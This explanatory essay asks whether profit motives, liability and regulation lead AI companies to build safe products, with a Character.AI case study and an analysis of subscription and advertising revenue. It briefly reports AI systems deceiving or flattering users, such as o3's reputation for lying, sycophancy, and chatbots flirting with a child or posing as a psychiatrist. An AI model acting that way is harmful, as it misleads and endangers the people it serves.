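# Profit, customers and shareholders: can market pressure make AI companies build safe products?

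## What would make a profit-seeking company spend money on safety?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies get their money from several groups. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell subscriptions to individuals, charge businesses and governments to use their models, and raise large sums from private investors. Google and Meta build AI into services that advertisers mostly pay for, and they answer to public shareholders. Any of these groups can take its money elsewhere. According to a familiar argument in economics, this threat alone will make a company careful. A product that injures its buyers, deceives them or leaks their data will sell worse than a safer rival, so even a company that cares only about profit will spend money on safety, as it does on speed or design.

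This pressure, called market discipline, is the loss of sales, revenue or funding that a company suffers because its product is unsafe, or would expect to suffer if it were. Where market discipline works well, few companies will visibly lose customers over safety, because the expected loss will have led them to fix faults before anyone left. Seeing few such losses is therefore weak evidence of whether market discipline is working.

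Safety failures include a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose, an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, a model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers and a system that its makers can no longer control. The argument that market pressure can make companies prevent such failures is much stronger for some of them than for others.

### The argument and the people who make it

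*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), whose three authors all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, applied the economics of product safety to AI. If buyers know how safe a product is, they will refuse it if it is too dangerous, or pay less for it than for a safer alternative. Economists call the most a person would pay to get or avoid a feature that person's willingness to pay, and safety is one such feature. An unsafe release also damages the company's reputation and makes lawsuits and new rules more likely. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to consider all of this before it releases anything, even if its only goal is profit.

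An unsigned explainer, *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, gives a simple example. A household robot is told to put a knife in the dishwasher but stabs its owner instead. The owner or the surviving family sues the manufacturer and buys another brand next time. Over the years, manufacturers learn to build robots that don't do this.

That explainer credits the view to the economist Robin Hanson, who states it most fully in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with law and competition pushing each of them toward civil, lawful behaviour that customers prefer. Makers and customers together roughly choose the values an AI acts on, see those values at work every day, and can test them in unusual situations. He writes that when something goes wrong, these organisations and their customers are the ones "who mostly pay the price",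 so both have good reason to keep watch. He expects the worst failures to resemble a manager stealing from a firm's owners, which hurts the owners but usually not anyone else. He concedes that competing firms sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, or harm everybody a little through things like pollution, but he calls such cases rare. For failures that might hurt outsiders more, he would extend liability law.

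*Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted the core of this argument and called it "common sense throughout". That may be so, but the argument depends on the factual claims made by the words "mostly" and "rare", and Hanson's essay offers no figures for either.

Market pressure also depends on small failures coming before large ones. In a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson predicted that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act. Askell and colleagues are less sure. They argue that if progress comes in a sudden leap, a company could gain a huge advantage from a system before any customer could respond to its faults.

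Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, is often grouped with Hanson as an optimist, but his argument is different. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he said of a dangerous AI, at a press event in Paris in June 2023, that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He compared the worry to asking in 1930, before turbojets existed, how anyone would make one safe. Engineers later made them extremely reliable. His argument relies on the competence and good sense of the people who build the machines, not on pressure from customers. A defender of markets could add that airlines want safe engines, which gives manufacturers a motive to build them, but LeCun did not. He opposed regulating research, but in a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*,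 he said that he was "all for regulating products".

The history of aviation also weakens the case for leaving safety to the seller. When LeCun made the comparison at greater length in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, stressing the decades of fine-tuning that made airliners safe, the magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that is fairly optimistic about markets, lists early twentieth-century aviation among the industries in which companies neglected safety because other people suffered the consequences.

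Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, thinks that customers and regulators will do most to shape AI's values, whereas some people expect the first team to build a general AI to impose its own goals on the future. He reasons that a company that ignores what its customers want tends to lose them to one that doesn't, and he already sees this pressure in how OpenAI turned its GPT-4 model into a commercial product. He grants that economies of scale in AI may leave only a few large companies, which would weaken the pressure. But he assumes that researchers will have solved alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, so his argument doesn't show whether profit-seeking companies would pay to solve it. An AI that serves its customer faithfully could also be unsafe for the people the customer uses it against.

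Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei believes the market will reward safe AI. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way his company competes can start a "race to the top", in which rivals have to match its safety practices. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* gives some support to this view, reporting that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. But Daniela Amodei's remark is true of almost any product, including many that turned out to be dangerous. A company learns little from what customers say they want unless it also knows what differences in safety they can detect and how much they would pay for them.

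### Customers, courts and regulators

Askell and colleagues identify three pressures on a company to make its products safe: market forces, liability law and regulation. Customers can buy a product, pay less for it or go elsewhere. Courts can make a company pay damages after an injury, and the prospect of paying them can change what the company does beforehand. Regulators, or an industry body that sets rules for its members, can require tests or forbid a sale before anyone is harmed.

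Customer pressure alone will make a company spend money on safety only if several conditions hold at once. The company must know how dangerous its product is. Buyers must know too, either before they buy or from seeing what happens to earlier buyers, and they must prefer the safer product enough to act on it. The harm must fall on the buyers, not on other people. And the company must care about a long enough future that a bad reputation would cost it more than the safety measure. Standard theory predicts that in a well-functioning market where companies and consumers both have perfect information about expected harm, companies will spend the right amount on safety for society as a whole.

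No industry meets all of these conditions, which is why courts and regulators exist alongside customers. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, yet they generally do not skip safety testing to get there. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market have together forced drug companies to bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect AI companies to face weaker versions of the same three pressures.

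### What buyers cannot see, and what they do not bear

Information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about a product's safety than the buyer does, is severe in AI. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers of complex machine-learning systems to have the same problem, made worse because even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produced a given output. A buyer could ask the company, but it has an interest in making the sale. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), LeCun, who has since left Meta, said "Don't listen to CEOs" because they have a vested interest in talking up the power of their products. He was talking about forecasts of mass unemployment, but chief executives have the same conflict of interest when they talk about safety.

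Buyers can judge most goods by trying them. A diner can recognize a bad restaurant after one meal. But buyers cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. Medical treatment is the usual example, because a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the treatment was the cause, and the same is true of a chatbot's medical advice. Rare harms make almost any AI product a credence good with respect to safety. Suppose one chatbot seriously harms 3 in every 100,000 users a year and a rival harms 1 in 100,000. A single user would need tens of thousands of years of use to notice the difference. Only someone who collects cases across millions of users can see it, and usually only the company does.

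Buyers can also wait to see what happens to others. Askell and colleagues point out that this leaves early users and the public exposed in the meantime, and that it offers no protection against an irreversible failure.

Third-party harm, which economists call a negative externality, falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, so the price does not reflect it. One example in the paper is software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms the defendant rather than the institution that bought it. Workers who lose their jobs to automation are often not the people who gain from it. Some harm is spread too thinly for anyone to seek payment for it, as when fake material makes everybody trust online sources a little less. In such cases the buyer may know exactly what the product does and still be satisfied.

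Microsoft, which sold facial recognition technology, argued in 2018 that buyers could use it to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards cost money, and a company that is not liable for misuse may never earn that money back. Microsoft asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing these risks.

### A rule for the company's decision

All of this fits into one line. A company that cares only about profit will pay for a safety measure if

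**s × p × H + L > C**

H is the harm that the measure avoids, in money, and C is what the measure costs. s is the share of that harm that buyers would have borne, and p is the share of the buyers' part that they notice and act on. L is the expected liability that the measure avoids, meaning the damages a court might award multiplied by the chance that it does. Society as a whole gains whenever H is larger than C, but the company will not buy a measure that costs more than s × p × H + L, even if it costs less than H.

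An invented example shows how large that gap can be. A chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms 3 in every 100,000 of them a year, or 300 cases. For $20 million a year, the company could cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, or 100 cases. If avoiding a case is worth $1 million, avoiding 200 is worth $200 million a year. That is $20 per user, for a measure that costs $2 per user.

| Invented case | s | p | L | Gain to the company | Does it pay the $20m? |
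|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers bear all the harm and see all of it | 1 | 1 | 0 | $200m | Yes |
| Half the harm falls on outsiders | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | $100m | Yes |
| Buyers bear it all but act on a tenth | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | $20m | No, it only breaks even |
| Half falls on outsiders, buyers act on a tenth of the rest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | $10m | No |
| The same, with $15m of expected damages avoided | 0.5 | 0.1 | $15m | $25m | Yes |

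Because s and p multiply, moderately low values of both can lead a company to reject a measure it would adopt if only one were low. In the fourth row, the company turns down a measure worth ten times its price, without malice or any error in its arithmetic. The last row shows that outside pressure worth $15 million, only 7.5% of the harm avoided, might be enough to change the decision. A fine that the company expects from a regulator works in the same way as L, while a rule that makes the measure a condition of sale means the company can't sell the product without it.

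The rule errs in both directions. It assumes that the company collects every dollar buyers would pay for the extra safety, which a company with rivals seldom does. It can also underestimate the company's losses, because a scandal can frighten buyers far more than their own risk warrants. Harm for which a court compensates the buyer belongs under L and should not be counted again under s.

H is also the company's own estimate, which may be wrong. Askell and colleagues warn that developers who are overconfident about their system will spend too little on making it safe, even if their customers are well informed. If the chatbot company believed its measure would prevent 20 cases instead of 200, the gain in the first row would fall to $20 million and the measure would only break even.

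Hanson's phrase "mostly pay the price" means that s is close to 1, and his view that hidden cheating is rare means that p is too. Where s is low, he would raise L. He is right on those assumptions, but the disagreement is about how often they hold for AI.

### Where the two shares are high and where they are low

Self-driving cars offer the best evidence for optimism about market pressure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay compares several companies and finds that the safer ones did better commercially. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture and deployed its cars cautiously, leads on safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse outcomes and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax culture. The essay treats this link as causal, which seems plausible because crashes are public and people know at once whose car was involved.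 But the sample is only a handful of companies, and by the essay's own account, Cruise fell behind in large part because a regulator took away its licence. The case is therefore better evidence for customer pressure combined with regulation than for customer pressure alone.

The same essay gives social media as a counterexample. The algorithms that choose what people see in their feeds are a form of AI, and critics have blamed them for many social ills, yet the companies arguably gave safety too little weight and the market did not correct them. The essay attributes much of the difference to how hard it is to establish what caused the harm. Nobody can easily trace one teenager's depression or one town's politics to a feed, and researchers still dispute the evidence. In the rule's terms, p is close to zero even for harm that falls directly on the user. According to the essay, some uses of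 AI will probably turn out like transport and others like social media.

The essay's longer historical record is harder to reconcile with Hanson's word "rare". American garment factories neglected fire safety, and meatpackers neglected the safety of their food and workers. Steamboat, mining and early aviation companies neglected safety too. The essay calls such races to the bottom "extremely common" and attributes them to the two weaknesses already described: companies could push the cost of poor safety onto others, and consumers and workers found safety hard to assess. The essay says the problem goes away once regulation makes companies bear the cost. It still predicts that market forces will be an adequate incentive against AI accidents in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps.

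Even a fault that everyone notices may cost a company little, because p depends on customers acting on the fault as well as noticing it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which had a reputation for lying to its users. He says people kept using it because it was the best reasoning model available. He thinks the market does reward reliability, but less than capability. This is one observer's reading, without sales figures to support it, but it illustrates why the simplest form of the argument is incomplete, since buyers choose a whole product and safety is only one of its features.

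The rule also leaves out motives other than profit, though real companies contain people who would rather not hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues make the same simplification but say they do not believe it. They use it as a worst case, reasoning that other motives will generally push toward safety, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. Competition can push companies away from safety by increasing what they lose by delaying, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) for markets where the first to deploy gains an advantage.

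The argument is weakest for a catastrophe that would strike everyone. The AI researcher David Krueger calls safety from such a catastrophe a common good, which we should expect companies to undersupply, and the rule shows why. If the harm fell evenly on 8 billion people, the 10 million users in the example would bear about one eight-hundredth of it. Switching to a safer rival would also protect a user only if other people switched too, so even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay more.

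## Do AI executives keep their products from their own children, and does that change what they sell?

Many of the people who run AI companies have children, and some outsiders find that reassuring. They reason that a company won't build anything its makers would refuse to give their own children, so whatever it sells should be safe enough for everybody else's. This "own-child test" seems to avoid two weaknesses of customer pressure. Parents can't inspect a chatbot, but they can hear what its maker, who presumably knows more about it, does at home. A parent's wish to protect a child also doesn't depend on sales, so it could make a company careful even when its customers notice nothing.

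The test works only if the maker knows about the danger, acts on it at home, and then changes the product for other people's children. Executives who talk about this in interviews mostly describe their own homes. Outsiders rarely learn from this what the executives know about the risk, and a rule at home doesn't by itself change anything for other families.

### Sam Altman's son

In April 2026 the journalist Laurie Segall interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for her podcast *Mostly Human*. She told him that in a sense he was raising her son too, because his technology would be part of every corner of the boy's life. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her*, he replied, "I hope you don't let him use it yet." She said she didn't, and asked when he would let his own son use it. "Not for a while," he said. *Veteran Tech Journalist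 And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), published by the podcast's distributor, iHeartMedia, includes more of his answer. Altman said he would rather be "on the late end of what's reasonable" and wanted his own son to play in the dirt for now.

Altman's answer expressed a view about age, and it doesn't show that the head of OpenAI thinks ChatGPT is unsafe. Fortune (2025) reported that his son was born in February 2025, so the boy was little more than a year old at the time of the interview. Hardly any parent would give a chatbot or coffee to a child who is still learning to talk, and that doesn't imply that either is unsafe for adults. Altman's answer is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is safe for a fifteen-year-old, or for a lonely adult who talks to it every night.

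His own use of the product is at least as informative. He told OpenAI's podcast in 2025 that he had used ChatGPT "constantly" in the first weeks after his son's birth and had since moved on to asking it about developmental stages. A bad answer to a question about a newborn could hurt the newborn, so he evidently trusted the product with his son's welfare when he was the one reading the answers. He told Segall he had changed his mind about older technology, specifically algorithmic feeds and small children using iPads.

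Altman's answer would be more informative in a dozen years, if he had a teenager by then and said which version of ChatGPT the teenager used and whether anyone supervised that use.

### Karandeep Anand's daughter

Character.AI is a better case study because its chief executive's child used the product and the company later stopped children from using part of it. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. Its app lets people chat with AI characters, many based on celebrities or fictional figures, and create their own.

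Karandeep Anand took over as chief executive in June 2025. The next month, he told CNN that he and his five-year-old daughter opened the app together when she came home from school so she could tell her favourite characters about her day. Families were already suing the company over harm to their children. Anand said he was confident in the protections it had added since the first lawsuit. He had also told users that he wanted to make the safety filter "less overbearing", giving the example of vampire fiction, where it might censor any mention of blood.

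By November his daughter was six, and he told TIME she was an avid user. Character.AI doesn't allow users under 13, so she used it through his account, with supervision. He said she spoke more openly to the chatbot than she sometimes did to him. He seems to have meant this as praise, but experts who worry about attachment to AI characters might see it as a warning sign.

Character.AI did well on the own-child test. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, let his own small child use the app even though he knew what the families alleged. Other parents could learn from this how the app was used in Anand's home, but very little about what could happen to a fourteen-year-old alone with the same characters late at night.

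### Why the company closed its chats to minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports an immediate limit of two hours a day, falling to zero by 25 November. Minors would keep other features, such as making videos and stories. To identify minors, the company introduced a model that estimates age partly from the characters a person chooses to chat with, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, techyes' copy of a report in The Verge.

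Character.AI was already under pressure when it announced the ban. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its characters, had sued in 2024, and other families followed. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was questioning seven companies, including Character.AI, about how their chatbots affect children. Reporters had found bots on the platform that imitated dead British teenagers, and one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The day before the announcement, two US senators said they would introduce a bill on the subject. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the ban to pressure from lawmakers and lawsuits, and Nolan reports that the company cited questions from regulators.

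Speaking to TIME, Anand instead emphasised new research, some of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, on sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to flatter users and support what they already think. He said the timing had nothing to do with the legal cases. He also said the long-term effects of talking to chatbots might be unhealthy, or at least that nobody fully understood them. Futurism's *Scratch That* was sceptical, noting that the announcement cited no internal safety research. If Anand's account is right, he learned about the risk largely from other companies' published work, which he could have done without having a child.

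His home life is a poor explanation for the decision, because it stayed the same while the policy reversed. His daughter was using the app in July, when he wanted looser filters. In August, according to Futurism, he told Wired that she loved it and that its disclaimers were clear. She was still using it in November, after he had announced the ban. Over those months, the pressure on the company changed and, by his account, so did the research.

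Being a father may still have influenced Anand's decision. In a TechCrunch interview, reprinted by Business Ghana as *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, he defended the trade-off by saying he had a six-year-old and wanted her to grow up in a very safe environment with AI. He also told TIME that her enthusiasm for the app's audio and video features had given him the confidence to build more of them for children. The second remark is more specific, and it concerns which product might succeed with children. The first is one that a chief executive whom bereaved parents are suing has good reason to make, whether or not being a parent affected his decision.

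One source of pressure was commercial. In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it remove characters copied from Disney films. The letter was partly about copyright, but a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General quotes Disney as alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children, and that this was badly damaging its reputation. Character.AI took the characters down. This protected Disney's brand, but children could still talk to other characters until the wider ban came into force.

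### What the company expected to lose

Character.AI seems to have expected a modest loss. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025) put its audience at about 20 million people a month, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18. State attorneys general later cited company records that give a similar share for the United States, just under 10% (2.1 million of 21.6 million accounts).

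Those figures depend on the birthdays that users typed in. A twelve-year-old who wanted an account had a reason to lie, and the attorneys general think the company probably classed much of minors' data as adult. TIME described Generations Z and Alpha, which include today's teenagers, as the core of the company's more than 6 million daily users. So the ban could have removed much more than a tenth of the audience if the company enforced it well, or much less if it didn't. Anand told TIME that "if it means some users churn, then some users churn", and he acknowledged to TechCrunch that teenagers might move to other chatbots, such as OpenAI's.

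Some of the teenagers thought the company was right to ban them. aggregoctt's *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, a copy of a TechCrunch report, quotes one who was furious about the ban but also happy, because "my addiction might be over finally". Another was disappointed but called the decision rightful, because people that age got addicted. These are anonymous forum comments and can't show how common such views were. But they fit poorly with the theory that customers punish harmful products, because these users believed the product was bad for them or for people their age and were still using it when the company shut them out.

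### What followed in 2026

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Even after the ban, Kentucky sued the company in January and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

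Anand stood by the ban. That spring, in themediabrain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he described Character.AI as an entertainment company and supported the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to keep AI companions from all minors. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes how adult users were meanwhile revolting on Reddit against advertisements, usage limits and "frustrating guardrails". Insofar as these users were pressing the company on safety, they wanted fewer restrictions.

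On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports from court documents that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of the cost of computing power and AI specialists. The company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators in a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Anand had already left to become Disney's chief technology officer.

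There is little evidence that the company failed because it did the right thing and lost teenage users, or because the market punished an unsafe product. The company did not list the loss of teenage users among those causes, and the audience figures are too inconsistent to show how many people left. Mint reports about 12 million active users, which would be a steep fall from 20 million a year earlier, but the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports more than 20 million a month at the time of the filing. Even if the lower figure is right, the advertisements and usage limits could account for part of the drop. The company's legal liabilities did come from alleged harm to children, but it lost so much on computing and salaries that it might have failed without them.

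The bankruptcy also showed that the ban had little protection. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and privacy, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they objected to relying on the company's own policy because it covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, users can get around it, it leaves the Stories feature open, and a buyer could drop it at any time. Anand had told TIME that he expected typed chat for minors to return once the technology was good enough.

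In December the company chose a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, as the buyer of the app. The cash part of the price was $24.7 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a technology licence. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that no accounts of under-18 users would go to the buyer and said that the buyer was committed to its safety standards. The states complained that the owners of Smirks and Pangs were undisclosed, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), and asked for a week's delay to the hearing due on 7 December, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026). Anand's conscience as a father may have contributed to the ban,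 but the new owners need not share it, and parents can't apply the own-child test to owners whose names are unknown.

### Apple, Snap, TikTok and Meta

Technology executives were limiting their children's screen use long before chatbots. *Peter Thiel and other tech billionaires are publicly shielding their children* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects the best-known examples. Steve Jobs of Apple told a reporter in 2010 that his children had never used an iPad. Evan Spiegel of Snap said in 2018 that he allowed his child an hour and a half of screen time a week. Apple kept selling iPads and Snap kept running Snapchat, so whatever concerns the two men had did not lead them to withdraw their products.

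TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, once said that his children were too young for the app. In 2023 he clarified that if they lived in the United States, he would let them use its under-13 version, which has vetted content and no posting or advertisements. His answer is more useful to other parents than anything Jobs or Spiegel said, because he named the age group, the version and the country. The under-13 version also shows how a company can act on concern about children without giving up its main business, by building a restricted product for them and leaving the adult one unchanged.

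This evidence is all anecdotal. Journalists write about strict technology executives because they make a good story, and give less attention to Elon Musk, who said that setting no social media rules for his children "might've been a mistake". To find out whether people in the industry are more cautious, a researcher would have to survey technology workers and other parents with similar incomes and children of the same age, and ask about particular products. Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites an average of 7.5 hours a day for Americans aged 8 to 18, but comparing that with Spiegel's hour and a half a week doesn't separate the effect of inside knowledge from the effects of wealth and age.

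At a large company, an executive's rules at home may have even less to do with what reaches children, because one person's scruples can get lost in the organisation. In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots. By Nolan's account, the documents suggested that a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comment on their attractiveness. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that the company had since removed them. Meta surely employs thousands of parents, and few of them would probably want such a chatbot for their own children. If the examples were in guidelines that Meta actually used, those parents hadn't seen them, hadn't objected, or had objected without success.

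Two months later Meta announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, though not with its general AI assistant. Parents would get summaries of the topics but not the full chats (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thought Meta's announcements that week were meant to head off legislation and reassure worried parents. The need to reassure parents is a form of market pressure, since parents who lose trust in Instagram may take their teenagers off it. But parents have to find the controls and switch them on, so the controls do least for children whose parents aren't paying attention. In August 2026 Meta agreed to broader changes for minors on Instagram and Facebook. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors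 Can Use Instagram*, presents them as forced on the company.

### How the test misleads

An executive may honestly report that their own child uses the product without trouble, but if they supervise the child, the report is nearly worthless as evidence about children who use it alone. Suppose that an app seriously harms 1 in 1,000 children a year if they use it alone, and 1 in 20,000 if a parent sits beside them. These numbers are invented, but some difference is likely, because a parent can stop a conversation that turns strange. An executive who supervises one child will almost certainly never see a problem, but if 2 million other children use the app alone, it will seriously harm 2,000 of them every year.

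An executive who forbids the product can mislead in the other direction, because a rich family gives up very little by keeping a child away from a chatbot. It can pay for tutors, sports and someone to watch the child in the afternoon, so even a faint doubt is enough to justify a ban. A parent who works evenings and can't afford a tutor might reasonably accept the same small risk in exchange for help with homework. The rich family's ban reflects both how dangerous the parents think the product is and how little their child would gain from it, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered.

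Executives can also keep a product from their own children and still sell it to everyone else, because keeping one child off an app costs the company no revenue. If the company barred all children, it would lose the money it makes from them and their attention, and rivals may pick them up. Anand told TIME it would be "really sad" if the teenagers he turned away went to less careful platforms, which is one reason he wanted a law that bound his competitors as well. A parent in this position can sincerely believe that a product is wrong for children and still conclude that withdrawing it would achieve nothing unless competitors did the same.

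Household rules can't protect a child from other people's use of AI, such as an AI-assisted attack on the local hospital, or from a system that nobody can control. Altman told Segall that his first priority was "to not destroy the world with AI". He has the same reason as any other parent to want that, but this hasn't kept him or the other parents who run these companies from competing to build more powerful systems.

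## Which kinds of safety does each source of revenue reward?

How much an AI company loses when someone stops using its product depends on who was paying. When a subscriber leaves, the company loses the subscription fee. When someone leaves a free version with advertisements, it loses only the chance to show them more advertisements. When someone stops using a model in their employer's software, the model's maker may lose nothing, because the employer decides what to buy. So a failure that costs one AI company a lot of money can cost another almost nothing.

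Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed that October for its first sale of shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing put revenue for the first nine months at $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Usage fees made up 79% of that and subscriptions 21%. Customers mostly pay usage fees by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Businesses also buy subscriptions for their staff, so this isn't exactly a split between businesses and individuals, but Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also puts businesses at roughly 80% of revenue. About 11,900 large customers, who each spent at least $100,000 over a year, supplied 74% of that year's revenue, and some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest.

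OpenAI reaches far more consumers. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week and names four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage fees and advertising. It puts advertising at a run rate of $1 billion, meaning that a year of sales at the recent pace would total that much.

### Subscriptions

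Claude Pro costs $20 a month, so a subscriber who cancels costs Anthropic $240 a year in revenue. People cancel a chatbot subscription because of problems they can see, such as outages, errors they can check, lost work and refusals of reasonable requests. They might also cancel after reading that their conversations had leaked. Subscriptions give a company good reason to prevent all of these problems.

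Subscriptions give companies much less reason to fix faults that users don't notice, and they can reward faults that users enjoy, such as sycophancy. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may be happier to renew than someone told that it will fail, and may never blame the chatbot if the plan does fail. Subscriptions also don't discourage harm to outsiders, since a subscriber who uses a chatbot to write convincing scam emails has no complaint about the product.

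A flat monthly fee has one advantage for safety, which is that the company has no direct reason to keep a lonely user talking all night. Each extra hour of conversation adds to its computing bill and brings in no extra money. The advantage is only partial, because heavy users are more likely to renew. A person who can't stop using Claude is also a likely buyer of the larger allowances Anthropic sells for $100 or $200 a month.

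### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. On 21 October it announced an expansion that would bring the total to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The advertisements appear only on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan.

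The paying customers here are advertisers, who want people's attention and don't want to appear beside anything disgusting. Disney's letter to Character.AI showed how strongly a brand can object to being associated with such material. Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to prevent shocking conversations, or at least to keep advertisements out of them. It gives OpenAI much less reason to prevent quiet, private harm that no advertiser will see.

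Users still matter because advertisers pay to reach them, but each one brings in very little advertising revenue. An advertising run rate of $1 billion spread over more than a billion weekly users comes to less than $1 per user per year. One Claude Pro subscriber brings in as much as the advertisements shown to about 240 average ChatGPT users. The figure must be higher for people who see advertisements, since many users pay for plans without them, and it will probably grow. For now, OpenAI would lose very little advertising revenue if a few thousand free users left over a safety problem.

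Advertising also makes long conversations more valuable to the company. With a flat fee, a long conversation is a cost, but with advertising each new message is another chance to show an advertisement and gives the system more information about what the person might buy. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* explains that the advertising system keeps track of details from earlier messages and, if the user has chosen personalised advertisements, can draw on non-sensitive information from past conversations. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* points out that people tell ChatGPT about their marriages and money worries. A user who depends on the chatbot too much is therefore worth more to an advertising business than one who asks a question and leaves. This incentive doesn't show that OpenAI has acted on it.

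The most obvious danger is that a sponsor could influence the answer. OpenAI says it has prevented this by using separate models and code to write answers and to choose advertisements. The advertising system reads the conversation, finds relevant advertisements, enters suitable ones in an auction and shows the winner, with a label, below the answer. Its choice doesn't affect what ChatGPT writes. Search Engine Journal notes that this is OpenAI's own description and that nobody independent has shown that the separation holds in practice. Users can't check it either. If ChatGPT recommends a running shoe, the user may find out whether the shoe is comfortable but not why ChatGPT recommended it, so an unbiased answer is a credence good.

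Samantha Jacobson, who runs OpenAI's advertising partnerships, told an industry conference that consumer trust was "the single most important thing" and that OpenAI would protect it even if that meant less revenue. She may well mean it, but Digiday lists earlier platforms that made similar promises, including Facebook, which settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011 and later let a quiz app harvest data on up to 87 million people. Digiday expects the real test to come when OpenAI's advertising target of $2.5 billion gets harder to reach.

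After OpenAI started testing advertisements, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep them out of Claude. It evidently thinks some people would choose or pay for an assistant without ads. The promise also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic already gets most of its money from businesses.

### Businesses that build on someone else's model

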